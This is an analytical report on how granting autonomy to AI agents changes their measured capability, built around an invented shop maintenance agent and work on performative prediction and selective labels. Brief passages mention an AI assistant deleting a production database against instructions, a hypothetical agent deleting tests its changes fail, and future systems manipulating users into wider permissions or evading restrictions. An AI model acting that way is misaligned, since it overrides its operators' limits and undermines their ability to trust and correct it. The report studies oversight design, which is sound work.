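# The circularity of autonomy decisions: when granting an AI system autonomy raises its capability

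## What an autonomy grant is, and three senses of capability

An autonomy grant is a decision that lets an AI system do more without human approval. It may give the system wider permissions, more tools, longer runs without supervision, or lighter review of its work. Developers grant autonomy when they set a product's defaults, companies when they decide how to deploy it, and users when they tell an assistant to stop asking before each step. They all base the decision partly on what the system can do. But what a system can do depends in part on the autonomy it already has, so a test before the grant may miss abilities that only the grant brings out.

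Such decisions are now routine. On August 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions of its coding agent would start in a more autonomous mode for subscribers to three of its plans. Users who had already pinned a different default kept it, but for many others the changed setting granted the agent more autonomy.

### One agent in three settings

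An online shop might use a software-maintenance agent to fix faults in its payment software. The agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, and the shop can run it in three settings. In the propose-only setting, the agent suggests changes and a programmer makes them. In the approval setting, the agent makes each change itself once a programmer approves it. In the unattended setting, the agent works through the night and releases its own changes to the live shop.

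| | Propose-only | Approval | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Read access to code and fault reports | Also write access and a test machine | Also the credentials for releasing software |
| Permissions | Suggest changes | Make a change after a programmer agrees | Make and release changes within set limits |
| Unattended work | A few minutes | Until the next change needs a decision | Hours |
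| Computing budget | One attempt per fault | A few attempts | Many attempts, some in parallel |
| Human review | A programmer writes every change | A programmer reads every change beforehand | A programmer reads the log next morning |

Real products come close to this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, plan mode in Claude Code is for exploring code before changing it, and Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode runs everything without asking the user, but a second model checks many of the actions in the background, so some actions may still need approval even when no human gives it.

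The first two rows of the table are easy to confuse. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system, such as internet access. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, with or without asking a person first. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a social media site. A system may have access to read posts but no permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish on the site but no access to it.

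If the shop leaves its release credentials in a file that the propose-only agent can read, the agent has the affordance without the permission, and only an instruction keeps it from releasing code. Agents sometimes disobey instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

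The rows can also change independently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each step, and many seem to have monitored Claude Code as it worked instead.

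How much review a setting needs depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil staff, contrasts a coding agent's commits to a repository, which people can reverse, with an agent's control commands for a chemical process, which they cannot. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. The shop can restore last night's code in minutes, but it would take longer to recover the money from a thousand wrong card charges.

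### Ordering the levels by what the user does

Three settings are enough for the example: propose only, act after approval, and act autonomously within bounds. They match the middle levels of a scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability and uses a finer scale of five levels, ordered by the role left to the user. It follows one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels while holding the model, tools and environment fixed.

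- Operator: the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search queries or summarising a page.
- Collaborator: user and agent share the plan and the tasks. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
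- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The "approver" level can be confused with the shop's approval setting. In that setting a programmer agrees to every change, which is a sign of low autonomy on this scale, since even an agent at the operator level may act on its own suggestion once the user accepts it. The unattended setting belongs at the approver level if the agent must stop before certain changes, such as changing how the shop charges cards, and at the observer level if the shop keeps only the log and the off-switch.

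Other scales divide the range differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one that ranges from a system that automates a single task, while a person directly oversees the rest, to a system that performs every task without oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses six levels and defines each by the rights a system exercises with no human present at the moment of action: first data access, then tool use, then action, then delegation.

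### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

"What the agent can do" has at least three meanings, which Sharkey and colleagues keep apart.

Absolute capability covers everything a system could do with any possible set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage is still absolutely capable of conversation. Contextual capability covers what the system can do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection is absolutely capable of browsing but contextually incapable of it. Reachable capability also includes what the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. For example, a model such as GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided can find a calculator if it can browse the web, so the addition is within its reachable capability.

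Let $C(A)$ be the set of things a system could do with affordances $A$, and let $A_0$ be the affordances it has now. Its contextual capability is $C(A_0)$. Its reachable capability is the union of $C(A)$ over every $A$ it could come to have starting from $A_0$, and its absolute capability is the union over every conceivable $A$. Each of these three sets contains the one before it.

Releasing software is outside the propose-only agent's contextual capability, but it may be within its reachable capability, depending on the agent's surroundings. For example, release is reachable if the agent can message the operations team and someone there would give it an access token if asked politely. Stix and colleagues expect this route to matter more with future systems, which may be able to manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances and permissions.

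Wider affordances increase contextual and reachable capability but do not change absolute capability. Anyone who says that granting autonomy raises capability must therefore mean contextual or reachable capability. Because wider affordances increase both, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine every proposal to expand a system's affordances, even when the model itself has not changed.

### What it takes to have a capability at all

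These definitions assume that we can tell whether a system is able to do something. But a model may fail a task because of a bad prompt, or succeed because it memorised the answer. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

The quotation marks are theirs, and the notion is minimal. A model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. One test is to alter the input. If the model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the "+" sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets this sum right, but it fails the test because its answer is still 57 when 23 becomes 24.

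On the full definition, a model has a capability if trying reliably leads to success under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, how software samples the model's output, and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around the model that feed it inputs and act on its outputs. A poor prompt can hide a capability without removing it, just as someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room.

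Harding and Sharadin also allow for narrower claims about a particular deployment. A perfect content filter would leave the model with its generic ability to write hate speech, but the model and filter together would lack it. This resembles the contrast between absolute and contextual capability, but the two accounts differ on what belongs to the system being tested. Harding and Sharadin usually count scaffolding as background, whereas Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases as parts of the system. Suppose the shop connects its agent to a database of old repairs, and the agent starts fixing faults it used to miss. The first account implies that the shop has brought out an ability the model already had, and the second that it has built a different system with more absolute capability. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention, which seems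 right, but anyone comparing results from before and after a grant has to use the same boundary for both.

### Reliability and the tendency to behave well

A capability in this sense requires reliable success under some conditions, which may be the most favorable anyone can find. An employer also wants to know how the agent performs under the conditions it will actually face. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately from average success, along four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or environment, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures cause.

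Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is not enough. For each task, let $p$ be the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. Two maintenance agents that each fix 90% of faults can score differently. If one always succeeds on nine kinds of fault and always fails on the tenth, it scores 1. If the other has a 10% chance of failing on any fault, it scores 0.64. The shop can keep the tenth kind of fault away from the first agent, but this remedy doesn't work for the second because it could fail on any fault.

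Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, but the distinction still holds. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". This applies directly to the shop, where a programmer catches many of the random failures in the approval setting, but they reach customers in the unattended setting.

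Reliability doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Sharkey and colleagues use "propensity" for a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another that it could equally do. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users could get it to comply with specially built prompts, so it had the capability and a propensity not to use it. Harding and Sharadin similarly explain that, for most capabilities, safety training makes a model try less often but leaves it as likely to succeed when it tries. A maintenance agent could be skilled and perfectly consistent and still habitually delete the tests that its changes fail. The shop has to base its decision on capability, reliability and propensity together, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other two.

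### Evaluation and elicitation

An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. It needs tasks, a rule for what counts as success, and a choice of background conditions. The shop might take fifty faults that its programmers fixed last year, count a repair as successful if the shop's own tests then pass, and allow the agent one prompt, three tools and an hour per fault. If the shop uses the result to decide whether to grant the agent more autonomy, the test is a pre-grant evaluation.

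Eliciting a capability means looking for the conditions that bring it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which lists the usual means: further training on the ability in question, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools will maximise performance. Further training makes it harder to infer that the original model had the ability, because Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new one. But they accept that if a very small amount of training brings an ability out, the original model probably had it.

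Elicitation is a search, and testers may stop too early. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, which someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. If the shop tests its agent only with propose-only tools, it learns only what the agent can do with those tools.

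### Two ways to decide wrongly

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil's framework turns such findings into a decision. Reviewers first assess what the agent is technically able to do, which sets the maximum autonomy they may allow. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering impact, reversibility and accountability, and choose a lower level if it is not. An agent that is too risky even for the lowest level must be redesigned. A capable agent can therefore end up with little autonomy.

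The procedure can fail in two ways. The reviewers may underestimate a system's competence and withhold autonomy it would have used well, or they may grant autonomy to a system whose dangerous abilities their assessment did not reveal.

Withholding autonomy takes up review time and leaves useful work undone. Stix and colleagues, who recommend holding affordances and permissions to the minimum a task needs, acknowledge that such limits also make the system less useful. Anthropic calls the accumulated result "deployment overhang", the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were drawing on abilities the models already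 had. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show how large the gap is. Anthropic compares its figures with an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but those hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the model's own running time may be quite different.

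The harm from wrongly granting an AI system autonomy depends on what the system then does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and called for better ways to find rare or suppressed abilities.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets the right level of autonomy for each class of task at the point where expected harm balances the cost of review. That target is sensible for a shop that knows both quantities, but each error begins with a wrong estimate of one of them. The shop can also make both errors about the same agent. It may underestimate how well the agent repairs payment faults and, because it tested only repairs, never learn that the agent can copy customers' card numbers.

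## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Suppose the online shop has run its maintenance agent in the propose-only setting for three months, and a manager must now decide whether to let it work unattended. The record holds many good suggestions for small faults and almost none for large ones, because the agent had only a few minutes per fault. The manager would like the record to settle the matter. The circularity argument gives a reason why it can't:

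1. What a system can do depends on the autonomy it has.
2. A pre-grant evaluation runs with less autonomy than the grant will give.
3. So the evaluation understates what the system will be able to do after the grant.
4. The people deciding base the grant on that evaluation.

The decision therefore rests on a figure that the decision itself will change.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The closest to a standard statement is Anthropic's conclusion, from its usage data, that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and that pre-deployment evaluations cannot fully characterise it. That conclusion concerns how independently agents work, whereas the circularity argument is about what they can do. Monte Carlo's *agentic autonomy is a trust score*, a software vendor's blog post, comes closer to the shop's problem. It describes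 teams that conclude agents aren't ready for production when the configuration was "too timid to show what the system could do". The post is opinion, and it covers only the error of withholding autonomy. The individual premises have other defenders, and each has critics.

### Does capability depend on autonomy?

Simple cases support premise 1. Stix and colleagues note that a system skilled at using email can't exercise the skill until someone connects it to an email account. The same holds for dangerous abilities. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model that is safe while it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools, because safety training on its text may not carry over to its actions.

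The software around a model (its scaffold) also affects what the model can do. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports experiments in which the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid data policies with a strong one.

The best objection comes from Sharkey and colleagues' definitions, under which wider affordances do not change a system's absolute capability. If testers could measure absolute capability before granting autonomy, the grant could not raise the measured level, and there would be no circularity.

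The first reply is that the manager's decision concerns contextual capability. The shop neither gains from a repair nor loses from a theft that the agent could carry out only with access it will never have. The second is that testers can't measure absolute capability directly, because they can try only a few sets of affordances, and their result again depends on which ones they gave the system. A good estimate of absolute capability would still help in assessing dangerous abilities, since an agent that can't copy card numbers under any conditions won't do so at night. It would help much less in assessing usefulness, because absolute capability may far exceed what the agent does on an ordinary working day.

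### Revealing an ability and creating one

The objection also assumes that the system stays the same after the grant, which is often true. If the shop gives its agent release credentials and the agent releases a correct repair, the grant has revealed an ability the agent already had. But a grant can also help to create an ability, because an agent that works unattended for months may learn on the job. It might keep notes on the odd behaviour of the shop's payment provider and then fix faults that it could not have fixed at the start with any tools.

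*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes assistance from learning. It defines a capability as the set of targets a system can reach within given work budgets and input limits. Under its definitions, assistance changes the task input to make a target easier to reach while the system's stored state stays fixed. Learning occurs when earlier work leaves a component in the stored state that reduces the least work a target needs in a matched comparison.

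The shop can test this by putting the agent back into the propose-only setting after three months of unattended work and running two copies on the same faults, one with its notes and one without. If the copy with notes does better, the unattended months added to the agent's capability. If both do only as well as the agent did in spring, any improvement during those months came from the wider affordances.

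An agent can store notes without gaining a new ability. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) studies agents that compress their experience into lasting artifacts, and reports that compression discards the circumstances of the original attempt, the causes of failure and the alternatives. It therefore proposes a series of tests. First, the artifact must exist and feed into later decisions. Second, the agent's actions with and without it must differ by more than sampling noise, in the same state and with the same interface. A maintenance agent that fills a folder with notes but acts as before fails this test. The last test is that a later version must add new benefits without losing the old ones.

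The difference matters for the circle because a better pre-grant evaluation could find an ability that the agent already has and a grant would merely reveal. For an ability the agent has yet to acquire, the evaluation could at most measure how fast the agent learns. The difference also matters if the shop changes its mind, because taking back the credentials stops the agent from releasing code but leaves the notes in place until someone deletes them.

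Sharkey and colleagues count a system's databases as part of the system, so stored notes can raise even its absolute capability, as training can. They also describe a case between revealing a capability and creating one. A model may be unable to mount cyberattacks until its prompt includes documentation for attack software, which it learns from. An agent with web access might find that documentation on its own.

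### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues seem to reject premise 1 for a different reason. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and point out that a capable agent can still consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

But being able to set two things separately doesn't show that one has no effect on the other. A gardener can choose how much to water a plant whatever its height, and the water still affects how tall it grows. The independence that Feng and colleagues describe helps the argument, because it lets a tester change the autonomy while holding the model fixed and see whether performance changes.

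Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" for how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, and "agency" for the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. As this report uses the term, an autonomy grant can change both, and the clearest support for premise 1, such as the email account, comes from what they call agency.

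Less user involvement can also change which abilities an agent demonstrates, even when its tools stay the same. At the operator level, the agent leaves long-term planning to the user even if it could plan well, so a manager who has seen it only at that level has no evidence of how well it plans.

Developers can set an agent's permissions, but the model and its users also help decide how independently it works. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

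### Do evaluations run with less autonomy than the grant gives?

Premise 2 is false of some evaluations. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) reports participants' accounts that vendors described health care AI agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning, but the deployed versions were tightly constrained assistants under human oversight. It concludes that benchmarks measure abilities the systems "will never be permitted to exercise". If a system will always work under a clinician's direct oversight, a score of 95% on autonomous diagnosis is little help in deciding whether to deploy it. The system has more autonomy in that test than in deployment, so any error may be an overestimate of its deployed capability rather than an underestimate.

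Coding agents are a similar case. Anthropic notes that models in METR's tests work without human interaction or real-world consequences, which is more independence than most users allow.

Autonomy has several parts, however, and a test can give a system more autonomy than the grant does in one part and less in another. The shop's test on fifty old faults runs without a programmer, which is more independence than the approval setting allows. It also runs on a separate machine with no release credentials and no customers, which is less access than the unattended setting gives. Safety benchmarks also limit access. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists some that let a model produce only text and others that give it a fixed set of tools, such as the 104 synthetic tools in the AgentHarm benchmark. An agent that can run any command on a company's server can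 do more than these benchmarks allow.

Premise 2 is most secure when the evidence comes from the system's own record at work. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents earn trust through consistent, observable performance, and that a human authority explicitly approve each increase in autonomy. Under such a policy, the evidence for granting the next level of autonomy always comes from a lower level, so premise 2 holds by design. A developer can try to avoid this by testing the system in advance with the full autonomy it would be granted, but a laboratory may not reproduce everything the system will encounter in deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the difficulty of evaluating capability and autonomy in open-ended environments among the main problems in testing agents.

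### Does the evaluation understate?

Step 3 doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is only that capability depends on autonomy, but the evaluation understates capability only if capability rises with autonomy.

If "capability" means the range of things a system could do, granting the system autonomy raises it. An agent that gains a tool can still do everything it could do before, because it can leave the tool unused.

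The success rate, however, can depend on whether someone corrects the agent's mistakes. Suppose a repair takes twenty steps and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Under approval, a programmer corrects the wrong steps, and nearly every repair succeeds. Unattended, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them, only about 36% of repairs succeed, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. A manager who judged the agent by the repairs it completed under approval would overestimate how often it succeeds alone.

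Two published papers make similar points. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* notes that heavy scaffolds can improve performance while reducing autonomy, because an agent with a detailed script only has to carry out a method that a freer agent must discover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it, and observes that a system with broad permissions may still perform poorly on long tasks.

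Step 3 should therefore be that the evaluation may misstate what the system will do. It will tend to understate the range of actions open to the system, including harmful ones, and it may understate or overstate how well the system does its job. The conclusion still follows, because it requires only that the grant change the figure. But a manager who assumes that every test understates performance will be too quick to grant autonomy to an agent that needs its reviewers.

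### Deciding on something other than measured capability

Premise 4 describes a common practice. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which Feng and colleagues consider insufficient. They want evaluators to measure separately how much user involvement an agent asks for. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a design that turns an agent's running score directly into permissions. A score of 41 to 70 lets the agent perform write operations, with human approval for the risky ones. A score of 91 to 100 gives it full access, with an audit only afterwards.

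Autonomy decisions don't have to be based on capability. Stix and colleagues would prefer a framework built on capabilities, but think policymakers can't yet use one for loss of control, their term for severe events in which people can no longer direct or contain an AI system. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities could cause such an event, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level each becomes dangerous. Developers' thresholds also measure different things. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether AI had substantially accelerated AI progress. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous in combination, even if none crossed its own threshold.

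They propose basing the decision on three things outside the system: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context covers both the use and the surroundings. A system that transcribes archived documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps it select targets. They would refuse some contexts outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For each affordance, the decision-maker asks whether the task requires it, lists every action it could enable and what might go wrong, and then limits it through permissions. They want the whole assessment repeated at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

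Release credentials would let the agent replace the shop's payment page, and a faulty payment page could charge customers twice. The shop might therefore let the agent release changes only to parts of the site that never handle card payments. It can justify that limit without knowing how good the agent is.

This removes the circularity from judgements about danger, because the shop assumes the worst about what the agent could do with each affordance and so doesn't need a figure from a restricted test. As a result, it will often withhold autonomy that the agent would have used well. The shop also still depends on estimates of capability in two ways. First, before it asks what a task requires, it must have decided to give the agent that task, presumably because it thought the agent competent. Second, the limits work only if the system can't get around them. Much more advanced systems might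 talk people into wider permissions, and they might also evade the restrictions in ways nobody foresees, as Stix and colleagues accept. At that point the shop needs to know the agent's reachable capability.

A more radical proposal is to rule out some levels of autonomy regardless of test results. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed products and research, listed values such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and examined how greater autonomy affects each. They found that both benefits and risks grow for some values, including efficiency, and that risks to safety, security and privacy rise as users cede control. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy that would outweigh the foreseeable harms, and favoured semi-autonomous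 systems that leave people some control.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. Even if the computers had had a good record up to that night, people would still have needed to check the warning.

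Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control over any general artificial intelligence that is built. They are responding to those who want fully autonomous systems because such an intelligence might help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

A ban of this kind doesn't rest on a pre-grant evaluation, so the circularity can't affect it, but its reach is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level, whereas their definition adds the condition "beyond predefined constraints". The shop's agent writes and runs code on a restricted test machine, so it is banned under the scale but not under the definition. If the definition governs, most of the decisions companies face concern agents below the banned level. For those agents, Mitchell and colleagues say the balance of risk and benefit depends on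 the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the nature of human involvement, and the manager still has to judge what the agent can do.

### A model with three levels of autonomy

An invented model shows how the circle behaves when people do decide on measured capability. Let $a$ be the agent's autonomy: 0 for propose-only, 0.5 for approval and 1 for unattended. Let $c$ be the capability it shows in a test at that level, with

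$$c = 0.3 + 0.6a.$$

The agent therefore scores 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Each month, the shop uses the latest score to choose the next level.

Under a trust rule, the score measures useful skill, and the shop grants more autonomy for more skill. It chooses level 0 if $c$ is below 0.5, level 0.5 if $c$ is at least 0.5 but below 0.7, and level 1 if $c$ is 0.7 or more. Under a danger rule, the score measures a harmful ability, such as copying card numbers. The shop chooses level 1 if $c$ is below 0.5 and level 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the example uses the same formula for both kinds of ability.

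| Autonomy now | Score in the test | Next level under the trust rule | Next level under the danger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A setting is self-consistent if the capability the agent shows at that level is exactly what the rule requires for it. Under the trust rule, all three levels are self-consistent. A shop that starts the agent at propose-only sees a score of 0.3 and keeps it at propose-only, while another shop that starts the same agent unattended sees 0.9 and keeps it unattended. Each manager has a test result that supports the decision, though the shops differ only in the level at which they started.

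Under the danger rule, no level is self-consistent. The propose-only agent looks harmless, so the shop lets it work unattended. At the next review it looks dangerous, so the shop withdraws the grant. A month later it looks harmless again, and the decision keeps reversing at every review even though the model inside the agent never changes.

The rules behave differently because their feedback runs in opposite directions. Under the trust rule, more autonomy raises the score and a higher score never lowers the autonomy, so the effect of a decision supports that decision. With a finite number of levels, such a rule always has at least one self-consistent setting, because an agent that starts at the lowest level either stays put or moves up at each review, and it must eventually stop moving. Under the danger rule, more autonomy also raises the score, but a higher score never raises the autonomy,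 so granting autonomy weakens the case for it. Such a rule has at most one self-consistent setting. If there were two, the higher level would produce a score at least as high as the lower level does, so the rule would assign a level no higher than the lower one. This contradicts the assumption that the rule keeps the agent at the higher level.

Both results depend on how strongly autonomy affects capability. With a number $b$ in place of 0.6 in the formula, all three levels are self-consistent under the trust rule only if $b$ is at least 0.4 and below 0.8. Below 0.4, every starting point leads down to propose-only. Under the danger rule, the reversals occur only if $b$ is at least 0.2, because below that the unattended agent scores under 0.5 and keeps its grant. The thresholds matter too. If the shop lowered those in the trust rule from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.6, an agent that started with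 propose-only would reach the unattended setting after two reviews.

A buffer between promotion and demotion doesn't remove either problem. The AWS design promotes an agent only when its score is 5 points above the floor of the next tier, and demotes it only at the floor, so small fluctuations in the score don't move an agent back and forth across a boundary. Under the danger rule, though, the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, and a buffer wide enough to cover that jump would stop the shop from ever making the grant or from ever withdrawing it. Under a trust rule, a buffer makes the starting point matter more. In the AWS design, the tier above the supervised one runs from 71 to 90, so an agent with a steady score of 73 stays in whichever of the two tiers it starts in.

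### What the theory of performative prediction adds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of predictions that change what they predict in *Performative Prediction*. In their opening example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction rule "performatively stable" if it is the best rule for the data that result from using it. A self-consistent setting is the same idea applied to a level of autonomy.

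They also construct a case with no stable point. A forecaster must choose a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 0 if the number is at least one half and 1 if it is smaller. A forecaster who keeps changing the number to match the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as the shop does under the danger rule.

A more gradual rule can end the alternation. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. Their condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the rule changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails.

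A simple version of the shop's model lets autonomy take any value from 0 to 1 and replaces the sharp danger rule with $a = 1 - c$. Substituting the formula for $c$ gives $a_{\text{next}} = 0.7 - 0.6a$. Starting from propose-only, autonomy goes 0, 0.7, 0.28, 0.53, 0.38 and so on, converging on about 0.44 because each review reduces the remaining distance to 60% of its previous value. If the shop reacted twice as strongly to the score, each review would multiply the distance by 1.2, and the swings would grow until they reached the limits.

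A stable level of autonomy can still be a bad one. At an autonomy of 0.44, the agent's harmful ability scores 0.56, which is above the 0.5 that the shop first thought acceptable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best available choice, and gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst one. Under the trust rule, the shop that keeps its agent on propose-only has also reached a stable setting, and may be wasting most of what the agent could do.

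If the manager knew the whole formula, neither rule would cause trouble, because the manager would look up the score at each proposed level instead of the present one. Under the trust rule, the unattended setting scores 0.9, which is enough to justify it. Under the danger rule, only the propose-only setting stays below 0.5, so the shop would keep the agent there and never reverse itself. But the manager sees only the score at the present level. Perdomo and colleagues likewise assume that decision-makers don't generally know how their decisions will change the data.

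### The selective labels problem

Courts, banks and hospitals have long had records with this kind of gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, examines data in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant on bail. The data used to train or test an algorithm therefore lack outcomes for defendants who were refused bail, and they may be quite different from those who were released.

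Wrongly refusing autonomy is harder to detect than wrongly granting it, because a refusal leaves no outcome to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender whose loan officers approved or refused applications. When an officer approved a loan that an algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but there was no such record when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved. Similarly, an agent that misuses its autonomy is likely to leave evidence, such as complaints and incident reports, that the shop can use to correct its decision, but refusing autonomy to an agent that would have used it well produces no such evidence.

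D'Amour explains how to measure the resulting uncertainty. Suppose the algorithm would approve 40% of all applicants and the officers approved three quarters of those. The officers refused the other quarter, 10% of all applicants, so nobody knows whether this ambiguous group would have repaid. If wrong refusals and wrong approvals count equally, the estimated difference in performance between algorithm and officers has a range of 0.2, twice the size of the ambiguous group. This is because the whole group counts against the algorithm if they would all default, and against the officers if they would all repay. A shop that has never let its agent work unattended faces much more uncertainty than this lender, because it doesn't know how any unattended run would turn out.

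Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to fill part of the gap. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the lenient judges' records contain some of the missing outcomes. Their method, contraction, uses these records to compare an algorithm with human judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues found algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. The comparison works because courts assign cases to judges roughly at random.

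Shops could try something similar by pooling their records, since some trust the same agent more than others do. But nobody assigns agents to shops at random. The more trusting shops may also have better tests, simpler software or more experienced staff, all of which may contribute to their agents' success. Even comparisons between judges need care, because a judge may act on information that never enters the record, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Similarly, a programmer who refuses a release may have noticed something that the log leaves out.

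Granting autonomy differs from granting bail in one respect. In the basic version of the bail problem, the decision hides an outcome without changing the person, whereas an autonomy grant changes what the agent can do and, if the agent learns on the job, may change the agent itself. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that in practice a bail decision also affects the behaviour the court wants to predict, because a defendant who has paid bail has a financial reason to appear for trial.

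One remedy from this literature would be a mistake for the shop. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that such cases would have turned out badly. This is reasonable when the experts know something about those cases. But suppose a hundred shops all start the same agent on propose-only, see a score of 0.3 and refuse to go further. Their agreement would look like strong evidence that the agent can't work unattended, though none of them has tested that.

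## How far autonomy raises capability, and which way tests err

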